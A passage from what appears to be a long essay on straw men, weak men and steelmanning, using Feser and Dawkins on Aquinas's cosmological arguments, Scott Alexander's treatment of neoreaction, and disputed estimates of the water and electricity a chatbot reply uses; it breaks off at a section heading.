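Feser goes too far when he calls the popular version "a complete fabrication". He says himself that most people with an opinion on the matter probably think the argument runs this way, though he adds in brackets, "Your Pastor Bob doesn't count." Students can also learn it from sources that are not hostile to Aquinas. According to an open textbook from Oklahoma State University, he reasons that "everything must have a cause" because nothing can cause itself. According to the study guide SparkNotes, he observes that everything has an efficient cause, meaning something that brings it about. Feser found much the same argument in a philosophy textbook whose author credits it to Aristotle and Aquinas, then treats "What caused God?" as a devastating objection.

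Real people hold the popular version of the first-cause argument. A critic who attributes that version to Aquinas is attacking a straw man, while one who takes it from Pastor Bob and then claims that the first-cause argument has failed is using a weak man.

Feser's main example is the atheist philosopher Robin Le Poidevin, who begins his criticism with a variant of the popular version, though he admits that nobody has defended exactly that argument. Feser compares him to a creationist who says that Darwinism is the claim that a monkey once gave birth to a human baby. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Le Poidevin made that admission and, as Feser reports, went on to discuss more sophisticated versions. But Le Poidevin also called those versions "modifications" of the simple one, which suggests that Aquinas and Leibniz were repairing a bad argument, when in fact they started from different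 premises.

The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse accused Feser of distorting Le Poidevin's words, and the biologist Jerry Coyne repeated it in *Rosenhouse on Feser on the cosmological argument* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011). Feser (2011) compared this to a child saying "I know you are, but what am I?" His tone didn't help, but he had a point, because even if he had misrepresented Le Poidevin, that would not show that any prominent philosopher held the popular version.

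### Aquinas's argument from ordered causes

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologica*, offers five brief arguments for God's existence, known as the Five Ways. The second concerns causes that depend on one another:

1. In the world around us, some things cause others, in an order.
2. Nothing causes itself, because it would have to exist before itself.
3. In such an order, the first cause acts on the intermediate causes, and they produce the last effect.
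4. Taking away a cause takes away its effect. So without a first cause there would be no intermediate causes and no last effect.
5. An order of causes that went back to infinity would have no first cause.
6. But there plainly are effects. So there is a first cause, "to which everyone gives the name of God".

Aquinas's example in the First Way is a hand moving a staff. The staff moves only while the hand moves it. He uses "first" to mean the most fundamental cause, acting now, rather than the earliest one. Florida International University's *Cosmological Arguments* calls this a "vertical" argument because the first cause has to exist at the same time as its effects. Aquinas believed the world had a beginning, but he thought people knew this only through revelation, and he meant his argument to work even if the world had always existed.

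Asking "What caused God?" does not answer this argument, because Aquinas never assumes that everything has a cause. He assumes that nothing causes itself, then argues that a series of dependent causes must end in something that does not depend on another. If his reasoning is sound, that thing has no cause, and asking for one is a mistake. Asking the question also does not show which step is wrong if his reasoning is unsound.

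The fourth step is probably the most vulnerable. Removing the first member of a finite series stops everything after it, but an infinite series has no first member to remove. Every cause in it has another cause behind it, so it is not obvious that anything is missing. Thomists, Aquinas's followers, reply that a staff has no power to push by itself, and that even an infinitely long line of staffs would not supply that power.

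That reply works only if existing things resemble staffs. Some philosophers hold instead that the natural world, once it exists, tends to go on existing without anything to sustain it, a thesis they call "existential inertia". If it is true, Aquinas's argument cannot establish that God sustains the world. Feser took the thesis seriously enough to write a journal article against it, replying to J. L. Mackie and several other philosophers.

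A critic can also ask why there should be only one first cause. Even if every chain of causes starts somewhere, different chains might start with different things. And a single first cause still might not be God, since an uncaused thing need not be good or know anything.

### Arguments from contingency and from a beginning

A second family of arguments, associated with the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, asks why there is a world at all. A contingent thing is one that exists but might not have existed, such as a tree or the Sun. In outline:

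1. Some contingent things exist.
2. Every contingent thing has an explanation outside itself.
3. All contingent things taken together are also contingent, since there might have been none.
4. So something outside them explains why there are any.
5. Whatever is outside them is not contingent. So there is a necessary being, one that could not have failed to exist.

The premise about explanation applies only to contingent things, meaning things that might not have existed. Exempting God from it is not a special exception, because the argument is meant to show that something exists that is not contingent. Feser compares the difference between "Everything has a cause" and "What is contingent has a cause" to the difference between "Everything is extended" and "Whatever has color is extended".

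Philosophers have attacked each part of this argument. David Hume held that we can conceive of any existing thing as not existing, which would mean that there are no necessary beings. He also thought it a fallacy to infer that a whole needs an explanation from the fact that its parts do. Other critics deny that every contingent thing has an explanation. In *O noes! I have to read Aquinas* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), Coyne suggests that the universe could just "happen", a view he takes from the physicist Victor Stenger. Philosophers call something that exists for no reason a brute fact.

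The standard reply can be improved by using the idea of a brute fact. In a 1927 lecture, Bertrand Russell said that if anything can exist without a cause, it may as well be the world as God. A commenter on Feser's blog defended Russell on the grounds that he offered believers a choice rather than accusing them all of thinking that everything has a cause. Skeptic Ink's *BOOK CLUB* (2008) finds a similar challenge in Dawkins: if the chain of causes has to stop somewhere, why not at the Big Bang? Feser concedes that the world might do as well as God if the argument were meant to establish only a brute fact. He replies that it is meant to establish something that could not have failed to exist, and the universe doesn't seem to be like that. The two sides are then at least disagreeing about a premise that somebody holds.

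Another version, the kalām argument, holds that whatever begins to exist has a cause, that the universe began to exist, and therefore that the universe has a cause. The medieval Muslim theologian al-Ghazali and the contemporary philosopher William Lane Craig both defend it. Asking "What caused God?" does not answer this version either, since its defenders believe that God never began to exist. Critics do better to dispute the premises. Coyne offers radioactive decay as something that happens without a cause, though Feser denies that modern physics refutes the causal principle. Others question whether the universe had a beginning, and they could cite Aquinas, who thought that philosophy could not prove that it did.

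### What Dawkins did with Aquinas

Dawkins says in *The God Delusion* that he has "the responsibility to dispose of the positive arguments for belief", and he describes the Five Ways as easily exposed as vacuous. He summarizes the Second Way in three sentences: nothing causes itself; every effect has a prior cause, which leads to an endless regress of causes; and a first cause, which we call God, has to end the regress.

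Dawkins says here that "every effect has a prior cause", not that everything has a cause. The first claim is much safer, since an effect is by definition something with a cause. His mistake comes in the objection that follows, which Catholic365 quotes, that the first three Ways make "the entirely unwarranted assumption that God himself is immune to the regress". Aquinas argues that the regress stops, rather than assuming it, in the steps about first, intermediate and last causes, which Dawkins leaves out.

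Sceptics as well as believers have criticised this passage. *Dawkins’ FAILURE to Refute Aquinas*, written by a sceptic for Secular Frontier, counts fifteen claims in the Second Way and five in Dawkins's version. The count doesn't prove much, because any summary is shorter than the original. The better complaint is that Dawkins kept the conclusions but cut the reasons for them, so a reader would think that Aquinas ended the regress without giving a reason.

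Dawkins also says there is "absolutely no reason" to think that a first cause would be all-powerful, all-knowing or good. Aquinas does give reasons, though they may be bad ones. *Summa Theologica* opens with a treatise on God of about 150 pages, in which he argues for God's goodness, knowledge and power.

Feser adds that Dawkins misreads the Third Way as an argument that the universe had a beginning. Aquinas says there that if everything could fail to exist, then at some time nothing would have existed. He draws this consequence from a view he rejects, to show that at least one thing cannot fail to exist.

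A popular book can't reproduce 150 pages of medieval theology, but Secular Frontier rejects this as an excuse for Dawkins because he set out to refute Aquinas, not merely to introduce him. In two sentences, he could have explained that Aquinas thinks later causes could not act without a first one, and replied that this may not hold for a series that never began.

### The reviews and the Courtier's Reply

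The literary critic Terry Eagleton reviewed *The God Delusion* in *Lunging, Flailing, Mispunching* (London Review of Books, 19 October 2006). He compared Dawkins on theology to a person lecturing on biology "whose only knowledge of the subject is the Book of British Birds". Commonweal quotes his complaint that people like Dawkins produce "vulgar caricatures of religious faith". According to Taylor, in *Tragic hero*, Eagleton also thought Dawkins seemed to imagine God as "some kind of chap". Eagleton wanted to know what Dawkins thought of Eriugena on subjectivity, Rahner on grace and Moltmann on hope.

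The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga also reviewed the book harshly, but he concentrated on its main argument. In *The Dawkins Confusion*, he called the book "an extended diatribe" and much of its philosophy "at best jejune". Dawkins's main argument, which he calls the "Ultimate Boeing 747", is that a God who could design a complex world would have to be at least as complex as the world, and therefore at least as improbable, so God could not explain the world's complexity. Plantinga objected that, according to much traditional theology, God is simple and exists necessarily, and that a being that could not have failed to exist is not improbable.

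The contingency argument is therefore relevant to Dawkins even if no churchgoer has ever used it. Its conclusion is that a necessary being exists. If that being is God, Dawkins's estimate that God is improbable is wrong, so he needs a reason to reject the argument before he can rely on that estimate.

Dawkins later responded to the claim that God is simple. In his introduction to the tenth anniversary edition, he quotes a paragraph in which Swinburne argues that a simple explanation postulates few causes and that theism postulates only one. Dawkins replies that a being who sets the constants of physics and listens to billions of prayers cannot be simple. Swinburne judges simplicity by the number of causes, and Dawkins by what the cause must be able to do. Readers can decide which matters more because Dawkins quoted Swinburne directly, as he had not done with Aquinas.

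The best-known defence of Dawkins is "The Courtier's Reply", a satirical post by the biologist P. Z. Myers on his blog Pharyngula, which Dawkins quoted in the preface to his paperback edition. Myers borrows Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor who parades naked while everyone praises his clothes. A courtier scolds Dawkins for calling the emperor naked without having read Count Roderigo of Seville on the leather of the emperor's boots, or Bellini on his feathered hat. Dawkins adds that most of us reject fairies and astrology without studying the literature.

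Skeptic Ink's *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013) outlines how the Courtier's Reply is supposed to work. An atheist argues against some conception of God, and a critic answers that the argument would fail against a more sophisticated conception or more sophisticated arguments. Comparing the critic to a courtier defending the emperor is meant to show that this answer is irrelevant. Whether it is irrelevant depends on what the critic has in mind. As Dangerous Idea's *The Courtier's Reply* (2011) argues, Dawkins may ignore a theological detail only if it has no bearing on his reasons for rejecting theism.

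Much of Eagleton's reading list is irrelevant in this sense. A theologian writing about grace usually assumes that God exists to give it, and if there is no God, the details of grace do not matter. Dawkins argues in the preface that because most theology assumes God exists, he needs to consider only the theologians who take seriously the possibility that God does not exist and then argue that God does.

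This is a sensible rule, but it requires Dawkins to consider theologians like Aquinas. In the story, anyone can see that the emperor is naked, and the courtier never offers evidence of clothes. Aquinas does offer what he takes to be evidence, so calling him a courtier assumes that his arguments have already failed. Evolving Thoughts' *inherit the windbags*, written by an agnostic, makes a similar complaint. It argues that some forms of religious belief survive the crude rebuttals of Dawkins and Myers, and that the Courtier's Reply presumes that these forms do not exist or do not matter.

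Some questions about God's nature bear on whether God exists. Dawkins's main argument, for example, depends on whether God is simple, even though that question sounds like a technicality.

### Is sophisticated religion too rare to matter?

In the same preface, Dawkins answers the charge that he attacks the worst of religion and ignores the best. He imagines a critic telling him to engage with subtle theologians such as Paul Tillich and Dietrich Bonhoeffer instead of preachers such as Pat Robertson and Jerry Falwell. Dawkins replies that the preachers "are not straw men", that subtle religion is "numerically negligible", and that for the vast majority of believers religion is much closer to what Robertson and Falwell preach.

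Dawkins is right that Falwell had many followers, and a writer who worries about religion's influence has good reason to discuss him. But this defence is about which kinds of religion are common, so it doesn't excuse the summary of Aquinas. Dawkins chose to discuss Aquinas, whose arguments are no weaker for having few readers.

The preface gives no figures for how common each kind of religion is, but Dawkins later supplied some from Britain. In 2011 his foundation commissioned Ipsos MORI to poll 1,136 people who had ticked "Christian" in that year's census. Asked for the main reason they thought of themselves as belonging to their religion, 46 percent said they had been christened or baptised into it, and only 18 percent said they believed its teachings. When asked which of four names was the first book of the New Testament, 35 percent chose Matthew. Only 17 percent went to church every week.

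Dawkins presents these results as evidence that many people call themselves Christian out of habit. They also raise a problem for his preface, because its contrast between crude preachers and subtle theologians leaves out what may be the largest group of British Christians. People who seldom go to church, and who most often say that being a Christian means trying to be a good person, don't sound much like followers of Jerry Falwell or readers of Tillich. But Dawkins's claim was about believers around the world, and one British poll cannot settle whether it is true.

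American results are closer to what he had in mind. In a December 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of American adults said they believed in God as described in the Bible, and about a third believed in some other higher power or spiritual force. That third is not negligible, but a person can believe in a vague spiritual force without having thought about it any more carefully than Falwell's congregation.

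Neither survey shows which arguments believers rely on. Ipsos MORI asked people why they considered themselves members of a religion, not why they thought God exists. Someone who was christened as a baby and is convinced that the universe needs a cause would naturally choose the answer about christening. Pew's question about the God of the Bible does not separate people who believe because of an argument from those who believe because of their parents or an experience while praying.

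Even a survey that asked for reasons would need a follow-up question. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she believes in God because everything has a cause, and he asks whether that includes God. If she has no answer, she held the popular version. If she says she meant everything that begins to exist, she held something like the kalām argument and stated it carelessly. If she says that she can't explain it properly but that philosophers have worked it out, her belief depends partly on whether their arguments are any good, and a critic cannot answer her without looking at them.

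### Which version each conclusion requires

The conclusion that most believers' stated reasons fail is different from the conclusion that there is no God, and an atheist has to defend each one differently.

Showing that most believers' stated reasons fail would not settle whether God exists. To show that they fail, Dawkins has to find out what those reasons are and answer them as believers give them. If the popular first-cause argument is among them, "What caused God?" is a proper answer to it. He doesn't need to answer Aquinas, except where believers rely on him. But he needs evidence of what believers' reasons are, and neither survey provides enough of it.

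An atheist who wants to show that there is no God can ignore Pastor Bob but has to deal with Aquinas and Leibniz. One sound argument for God's existence would prove him wrong, even if few people had heard of it. So he must answer the strongest versions of the arguments that anyone has defended, and any better version he can think of himself. He also needs his own argument against God's existence, just as the library's council needed its own reasons for abolishing fines.

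Which version a critic has to answer therefore depends on the conclusion he claims. Dawkins wanted religious readers to be atheists by the time they finished his book, and for that purpose it made sense to discuss the arguments they were likely to have met. But he also told them that the arguments of philosophers and theologians are "spectacularly weak" and that God almost certainly does not exist. To support those claims, he needed to answer the versions that philosophers and theologians defend. This is true even though he said "almost certainly", because he cannot judge how probable God's existence is without weighing the best reasons to believe in it.

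The same rule applies to Feser. His post gives good grounds for thinking that many popular objections to cosmological arguments fail, including the question of what caused God, but it does not show that any of those arguments is sound or give an atheist a new reason to believe in God. He acknowledges this near the beginning, where he says he is dealing only with the "non-serious objections" and leaves the serious ones to his books.

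## Scott Alexander's summary and rebuttal of neoreaction

In March 2013 the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a long, sympathetic summary of neoreaction, a position he rejected. In October he published a rebuttal of about 30,000 words. He took far more trouble than Richard Dawkins, who left out Aquinas's reasons when he summarized the argument he was refuting.

Neoreaction was a small online political movement that rejected democracy and wanted to return to older forms of government, especially monarchy, in ethno-nationalist states. Its best-known writer was Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug.

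### From the summary to the rebuttal

In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander traces his blog Slate Star Codex to the "rationalist community", a mostly online subculture of people trying to work out how to tell truth from falsehood. Some members had been reading neoreactionaries. Alexander wrote his summary, "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", for people who kept coming across intelligent neoreactionaries, found their claims repugnant or ridiculous, and could not find a short account of their beliefs. He said he had been one of those people six months earlier.

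The blog Isegoria reprinted the summary's argument that people who think they have heard every side of politics may have heard only from those who want to keep moving left. According to the argument, Western society has been moving left for several hundred years, from the divine right of kings to constitutional monarchy and eventually to the New Deal and civil rights. Someone who urges it to move faster gets praise for boldness, and perhaps a professorship, while someone who wants to reverse direction, by ending women's right to vote or bringing back segregation, gets fired and shunned.

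This is a clever argument, but its examples are poor evidence for it, because people have good reasons to shun an advocate of segregation whichever way society is moving. And even if society has moved steadily left and punishes anyone who objects, the change may still have been an improvement.

Alexander turned to that last question in Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), which he said was meant to rebut some common beliefs of the movement. He worried that in his March summary he had done "too good a job of steelmanning", emphasizing arguments he thought strong, and sometimes even correct, but that neoreactionaries did not really believe or consider most important. He would now attack their actual positions, including some he had left out of the summary because they seemed "really dumb". He warned that he would answer only some of the summary's arguments.

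The FAQ starts from the premise that progressivism has been spreading through the West since the French Revolution. If it has also been ruining society, Alexander reasons, the damage should appear as long, unmistakable trends in many countries. A bad decade, or a decline in Britain that did not happen in the United States, would not be enough evidence.

Alexander took his list of the damage from Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary blogger who had pointed to high levels of crime, suicide and debt, and to falling happiness and civic participation. Alexander checked these claims one at a time. The American suicide rate fell by about 20 percent between 1960 and 2002, and the British rate peaked in 1905. Anissimov's graph of rising government debt had not allowed for inflation or economic growth, and he corrected it when Alexander pointed this out. Of 26 countries with long records of reported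 happiness, 19 had become happier.

Alexander wrote more about crime than any other topic because, he said, much neoreactionary thought depends on the claims that progressives gave minorities legitimacy and that minorities cause crime. Anissimov had used a chart of "indictable offences" in Britain. Alexander objected that this count rises when police record more crimes or Parliament creates new ones, and changes when Parliament redefines existing ones. He preferred to use murder, because police nearly always hear about it and its definition changes little. His source for Victorian England gave a homicide rate of generally about 1.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.2 in modern Britain.

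Yarvin quoted a writer of the 1870s who said a man of average strength could walk through London at any hour without a thought of danger. Alexander replied that other Victorians were terrified. During a panic about street robbers who choked their victims, one advertisement offered a steel collar with spikes pointing outwards.

Alexander's murder figures are less decisive than he suggests. According to the same source, the Victorian rate rarely exceeded 1 per 100,000 by the end of the 1880s and fell further after 1900. So if neoreactionaries choose the years around 1900 as their golden age, the murder rate was slightly lower then than it is today, by Alexander's own evidence. A commenter on Isegoria did choose those years, and added that modern medicine saves many victims who would once have died. He cited research estimating that without four decades of medical advances, American murder rates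 would be up to five times higher. Alexander had anticipated the point about medicine for the United States, where aggravated assaults had more than halved in twenty years, but that does not address the comparison with Victorian England.

### Two complaints

The neoreactionary blogger Foseti, quoted in Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), thought Alexander's earlier writing had described most reactionaries faithfully but the FAQ had not. He said he had never read the argument that everything is getting worse "from any reactionary anywhere". He said reactionaries really thought that huge improvements in technology had hidden huge declines in nearly everything else. The philosopher Nick Land went further on his own blog, arguing that progressives were spending the gains of capitalism on things that would eventually destroy it.

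Foseti was exaggerating. The FAQ quotes Anissimov describing a society "in a state of severe decline", so Alexander had not invented his opponent. Alexander also said at the start that neoreactionaries disagreed with one another and that he would mostly use Anissimov and Yarvin as his foils. But he then called the belief in general decline "a staple of Reactionary thought", and a few lines later remarked that reactionaries usually avoid being as specific as Anissimov. He liked Anissimov as an opponent partly because he stated his theories plainly and gave evidence for them. That made Anissimov's claims easy to check, but if most reactionaries avoided being so specific, he was not typical of them.

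In March 2014 Alexander added a note to the FAQ. Many reactionaries had complained that he treated them all as agreeing with Anissimov, and he said the complaint seemed reasonable. He also said the part about whether everything is getting worse was weaker than it should be. In Aikin and Casey's terms, Alexander had come close to a weak man argument, though he did so unusually openly, naming his opponents and explaining why he had chosen them.

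Foseti's version is harder to refute than Anissimov's, but that does not make it better supported. Another commenter on Isegoria asked what evidence could count against it, since a defender could credit any favourable statistic to technology. One person replied that political ideas are not scientific theories and don't need to be falsifiable. The man who wrote about medicine and murder gave a better answer when he suggested splitting neoreaction into separate claims and testing each one.

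The opposite complaint is that the March summary made the movement look better than its own writers had. Alexander's worry that he had steelmanned it too well is the clearest published statement of this. His critics have tended to make a broader charge. The blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) says that he "carries water for far right ideas". Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) accuses the New York Times reporter Cade Metz of repeatedly hinting, without evidence, at a connection between Slate Star Codex and online ethnonationalism. Someone could believe either claim about Alexander without thinking that he had improved anyone's arguments.

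Alexander feared that the summary contained arguments neoreactionaries did not rely on, while Foseti recognized it as theirs. Foseti was better placed to know what he believed, but people can also adopt a good argument that someone gives them. Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* gives this as a reason not to offer an opponent a stronger case for raising the minimum wage. The opponent may adopt it, and the person who supplied it can't tell whether it persuaded him or only gave him a better excuse. Similarly, neoreactionaries' approval of the summary is weak evidence that they held its arguments before reading it.

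### Did the summary win converts?

Ten years later, Alexander looked back in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, published on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the movement's supporters decided he must like it if he was engaging with it at all, and spent the next few years commenting on his blog. Its enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him. He tentatively concludes that the rebuttal was not worth writing. He doesn't mention the summary, although it would have given readers more reason than the rebuttal to think he liked neoreaction.

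None of this shows that the summary converted anyone to neoreaction. Alexander later surveyed his readers and let them choose "neoreactionary" as a political label, but the number who chose it doesn't show how they came to hold the view. Neoreactionaries had come to the blog because he wrote about them, so some of his readers would have been neoreactionaries even if he had converted nobody. To measure conversions, he would have needed to ask the same people about their politics before and after they read the summary, and preferably compare them with similar people who never read it.

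Alexander estimates that neoreaction never had more than "a few hundred very online people" and says that it went nowhere. If so, the summary can't have produced many lasting members. But he gives no method for the estimate, and he has an obvious interest in a low number. He also thinks that people attracted by the movement's better ideas moved on to other groups, such as campaigns for more house building or for new self-governing cities, and a count of neoreactionaries would miss them. Yarvin himself was still being cited in 2021, when J. D. Vance, who later became Vice President, mentioned him by name in a podcast.

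### The ideological Turing test

Isegoria praised the March summary for passing the "ideological Turing test". The economist Bryan Caplan had proposed this test on Econlib (2011) after Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this claim and meant the test as a way to check it.

In the original Turing test, a judge talks with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a critic has to state a view so well that people who hold it cannot tell the critic from one of themselves. He proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered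 to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

He added that a fair comparison needs people from the same field, since a novelist's failure to explain Keynesian economics would reveal little about her side. One of his readers also pointed out that people with minority views have an advantage because they hear the majority's opinions all the time. A libertarian economist might therefore beat Krugman without being any more open-minded.

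*Can You Pass an Ideological Turing Test?* recounts a test that Leah Libresco ran between Christians and atheists in 2011. In *Intellectual Turing Test*, Ozy Brennan, writing as ozymandias (2016), planned another between supporters and opponents of social justice activism. Nobody tested Alexander's summary this way, so "passes" was a compliment rather than a test result. Isegoria's readers knew who had written the summary and did not have to pick it out from several by real neoreactionaries.

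Building a steelman means finding the best argument available for a view, whereas passing the ideological Turing test means convincing the view's holders that you state it as they do. To pass as one of the residents who opposed the library's plan, a councillor would have to say, with conviction, that nobody would return the books. Talking about waiting lists instead would be a better argument, but it might well give her away.

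According to *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test*, steelmanning and the Intellectual Turing Test serve different purposes, and the test helps people build empathy with a perspective or trust with the person who holds it. The test may also require a critic to learn some bad arguments. In October, Alexander put back the points he had considered too dumb for the summary in an attempt to represent more accurately what neoreactionaries actually said, but Foseti's reply suggests that the result was less accurate.

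### The case against steelmanning

In "Against Steelmanning" (2016), Brennan uses an example of a Marxist and a liberal to show how a person trying to put an opponent's argument in its strongest form can lose track of what the opponent thinks. An argument seems strong to us partly because it starts from things we already believe. A liberal improving a Marxist's complaint about exploitation might, for instance, turn it into a complaint about low wages and suggest a higher minimum wage. The Marxist objects to wage labour itself, and so would not recognize the complaint or want the remedy.

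The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Brennan's essay that steelmanning is not a tool for understanding people. He thought it useful for someone who has met an idea only in a foolish form. A person who knows quantum mechanics only from the self-help author Deepak Chopra, for example, should try to imagine what a sensible physicist might mean before dismissing it. But someone talking with a person he respects should find out what that person actually means. Yudkowsky later added that attempts to steelman an argument usually produce something weaker than the real one.

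Rob Bensinger (2022) collected these comments with several of his own in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" that does not belong in most arguments. He argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, so replacing a mistaken belief with a more sensible one gets the answer wrong and makes the mistake harder to notice. He would rather people try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests by describing one another's beliefs and reasoning correctly, whether or not they can imitate the jargon.

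Bensinger also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who finds it unsatisfying to deal with steelmanned versions of his arguments because they "rarely resemble my actual views". This complaint is serious because steelmanning is supposed to benefit the person whose argument is steelmanned, though the people he has met may have done it badly.

Edward Clint makes a more moral objection in *Against Steelmanning* (Skeptic Ink, 2018). He argues that a straw man is wrong because it is dishonest, not because the argument in it is weak, and that a steelman can be dishonest in the same way. He borrows an example from Aikin and Casey about the Westboro Baptist Church, whose members picketed a synagogue with signs that read that God hates gay people. When one woman calls their views ridiculous, another asks whether they really mean that a nation depends on its people's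 moral fibre. That would be a more reasonable view, but it isn't the one on the signs.

Clint also finds steelmanning condescending, since it assumes that the critic already knows which of the other side's arguments is best. An argument that looks weak may be hard to answer. He doesn't object to writing out an opposing case alone as an exercise. In conversation, he recommends the ordinary principle of charity, which means choosing the more reasonable meaning when a remark is ambiguous. Bensinger would drop the word "charity" as well, because people use it both for being friendly and for being accurate, and the two can conflict.

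Most of these objections concern conversations between two people, but Alexander was writing for strangers. Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, points out that the readers of a public argument include voters, politicians and propagandists as well as the people it answers. A steelman that helps two friends understand each other might also give a propagandist material. This is the most relevant objection to Alexander's summary, which set out a case for neoreaction seven months before he published the rebuttal. The objection would be stronger with an example of someone using the summary as propaganda.

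### When nobody holds the better argument

Defenders of steelmanning reply that a stronger version of an argument may be true even if nobody holds it. A commenter in the discussion of *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad* gave the example of one philosophy paper criticizing another. The reader mainly wants to know which of the criticized paper's conclusions are correct. If its argument is bad but a similar one is good, a critic who refutes only what the author wrote will leave the reader with the wrong impression. Someone else in the discussion agreed that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider the strong arguments on both sides, but added that this holds whether or not a strong argument came from repairing somebody's weak one.

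Zack Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, thinks Bensinger has things backwards. If someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, Davis wants to fix the criticism, because the repaired version may expose a real weakness that he would otherwise miss. He compares this to a programmer accepting a colleague's suggested change with corrections of his own. Davis admits he could not pass an ideological Turing test for Islam or extrasensory perception, and doesn't have time to learn how. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass one for his views before they point out his mistakes, since fewer would bother.

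His comparison works best when both people want the same result. Two programmers can run the corrected code to see whether it works, and neither minds much whose idea it was. But a political opponent may mind a lot if a critic changes his argument and attributes the new version to him. Davis accepts that some people make an argument worse when they think they are improving it, and says the ideological Turing test is the right remedy for them, but these people are unlikely to know they need it.

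Another person in the same discussion describes arguing about free will for more than an hour with a religious friend. He was defending compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do. At the end, the friend said he must be right in some sense, since humans have free will and God already knows the future. She had objected mainly to his wording. If she had tried earlier to restate his view in terms she could accept, they might have discovered this in a few minutes. Here a steelman would have helped two people understand each other, which Yudkowsky says is not its purpose. It would have worked because the compatibilist was there to tell his friend whether she had understood him.

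Yudkowsky allows something like this. He approves of offering the version of someone's view that is most plausible "on my assumptions", as long as the other person is free to reject it. Bensinger's list of good norms likewise includes using steelmen to think of new possibilities. Both oppose passing off the result as the other person's belief. Davis mostly writes about finding out what is true, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

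The councillor found a real problem with her plan when she realized that the library might end up suspending poor borrowers' cards. She would have been foolish to ignore it just because no opponent had mentioned it, and wrong to tell the meeting that the residents had been worried about it all along. The same goes for neoreaction. A voter who wants to know what the movement stands for needs Yarvin's and Anissimov's own arguments, including the bad ones, while someone trying to decide whether democracy is the best form of government needs the strongest case against it, whoever wrote it. The FAQ was mainly for the first kind of reader, and it left some of the summary's arguments unanswered. Anyone who had found those arguments convincing in March still needed a reply to them in October, even after learning that neoreactionaries did not much rely on them.

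## Claims about the water and electricity a chatbot reply uses

The popular environmental objection to chatbots is that every message to ChatGPT wastes a bottle of water, so people who care about the environment shouldn't use it. Because it specifies an amount, this objection is easier to define than neoreactionary beliefs, which Scott Alexander and the neoreactionaries could not agree on.

The worry has a factual basis. Chatbots run in data centres, buildings full of computers that turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Many data centres remove the heat by evaporating water, and many of the power stations that supply them use water too.

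### From fifty replies to one email

The bottle-of-water figure comes from a group led by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, consumed 500 millilitres of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where it ran. They defined a medium-length response as 150 to 300 words, answering a request of up to about 800 words.

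They assumed that each request used 4 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity at the server. A 10-watt bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes. For an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, the calculation runs:

- cooling on site: 4 Wh × 0.55 mL per Wh = 2.2 mL
- generating the electricity: 4 Wh × 1.17 × 3.142 mL per Wh = 14.7 mL
- total: 16.9 mL, or about 30 requests to a bottle

The factor of 1.17 accounts for the electricity the building uses beyond its servers. Most of the water evaporates at power stations rather than at the data centre. The amount used per request depends heavily on location, so a bottle of water is enough for about 10 requests in Washington State and 70 in Ireland. The estimate leaves out the water used to make the chips, and Li and colleagues count training separately, at 5.4 million litres for GPT-3. They thought the true figure per request could be several times higher.

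In September 2024 the Washington Post published a far larger figure. Ren had calculated that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4, a newer model, took 519 mL of water. Verma and Tan warned in the article, *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify". illuminem's summary, *A bottle of water per email*, gives the article's electricity figure as 0.14 kilowatt-hours, or 140 Wh.

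That electricity figure accounts for the whole increase in water use. Dividing 519 mL by 140 Wh gives 3.7 mL per Wh, slightly less than the 4.2 mL implied by the 2023 paper. But the Post's email needed 35 times as much electricity as a GPT-3 request, though it was shorter than the responses Li and colleagues had considered. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, the blogger hauntsaninja found that the Post's electricity figure was 175 times higher than the estimate published by GPT-3's developers for an email of the same length.

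Other outlets then multiplied the result. Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* calculated that one email a week would take 27 litres a year. Futurism calculated that if a tenth of working Americans did the same, the total would be 435 million litres. Sentient reports that the Guardian and Forbes also repeated the claim. As it spread, people dropped the name of the model, then the length of the email, and usually the fact that most of the water evaporated somewhere else. Andy Masley, an independent writer who has become the claim's best-known critic, encountered it as "A ChatGPT search uses 500 mL of water".

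Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, called this claim a misunderstanding of the original paper, which had spread one bottle over dozens of prompts. That is true of the 2023 paper, but anyone who repeated the claim after September 2024 could cite a major newspaper for something very close to it. Their mistake was trusting the newspaper's bad estimate, which is more forgivable than misreading the paper's sound one.

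Ren told Sentient that the 2024 estimate was the best possible at the time. In a July 2026 interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley said that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". Ren's own criticism is narrower. He calls the estimate "time-specific, assumption-based" and says that nobody should use it to describe today's systems. He now suggests about 15 mL of water for an average chatbot reply, including power generation, which is close to his original GPT-3 figure.

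### What the newer figures count

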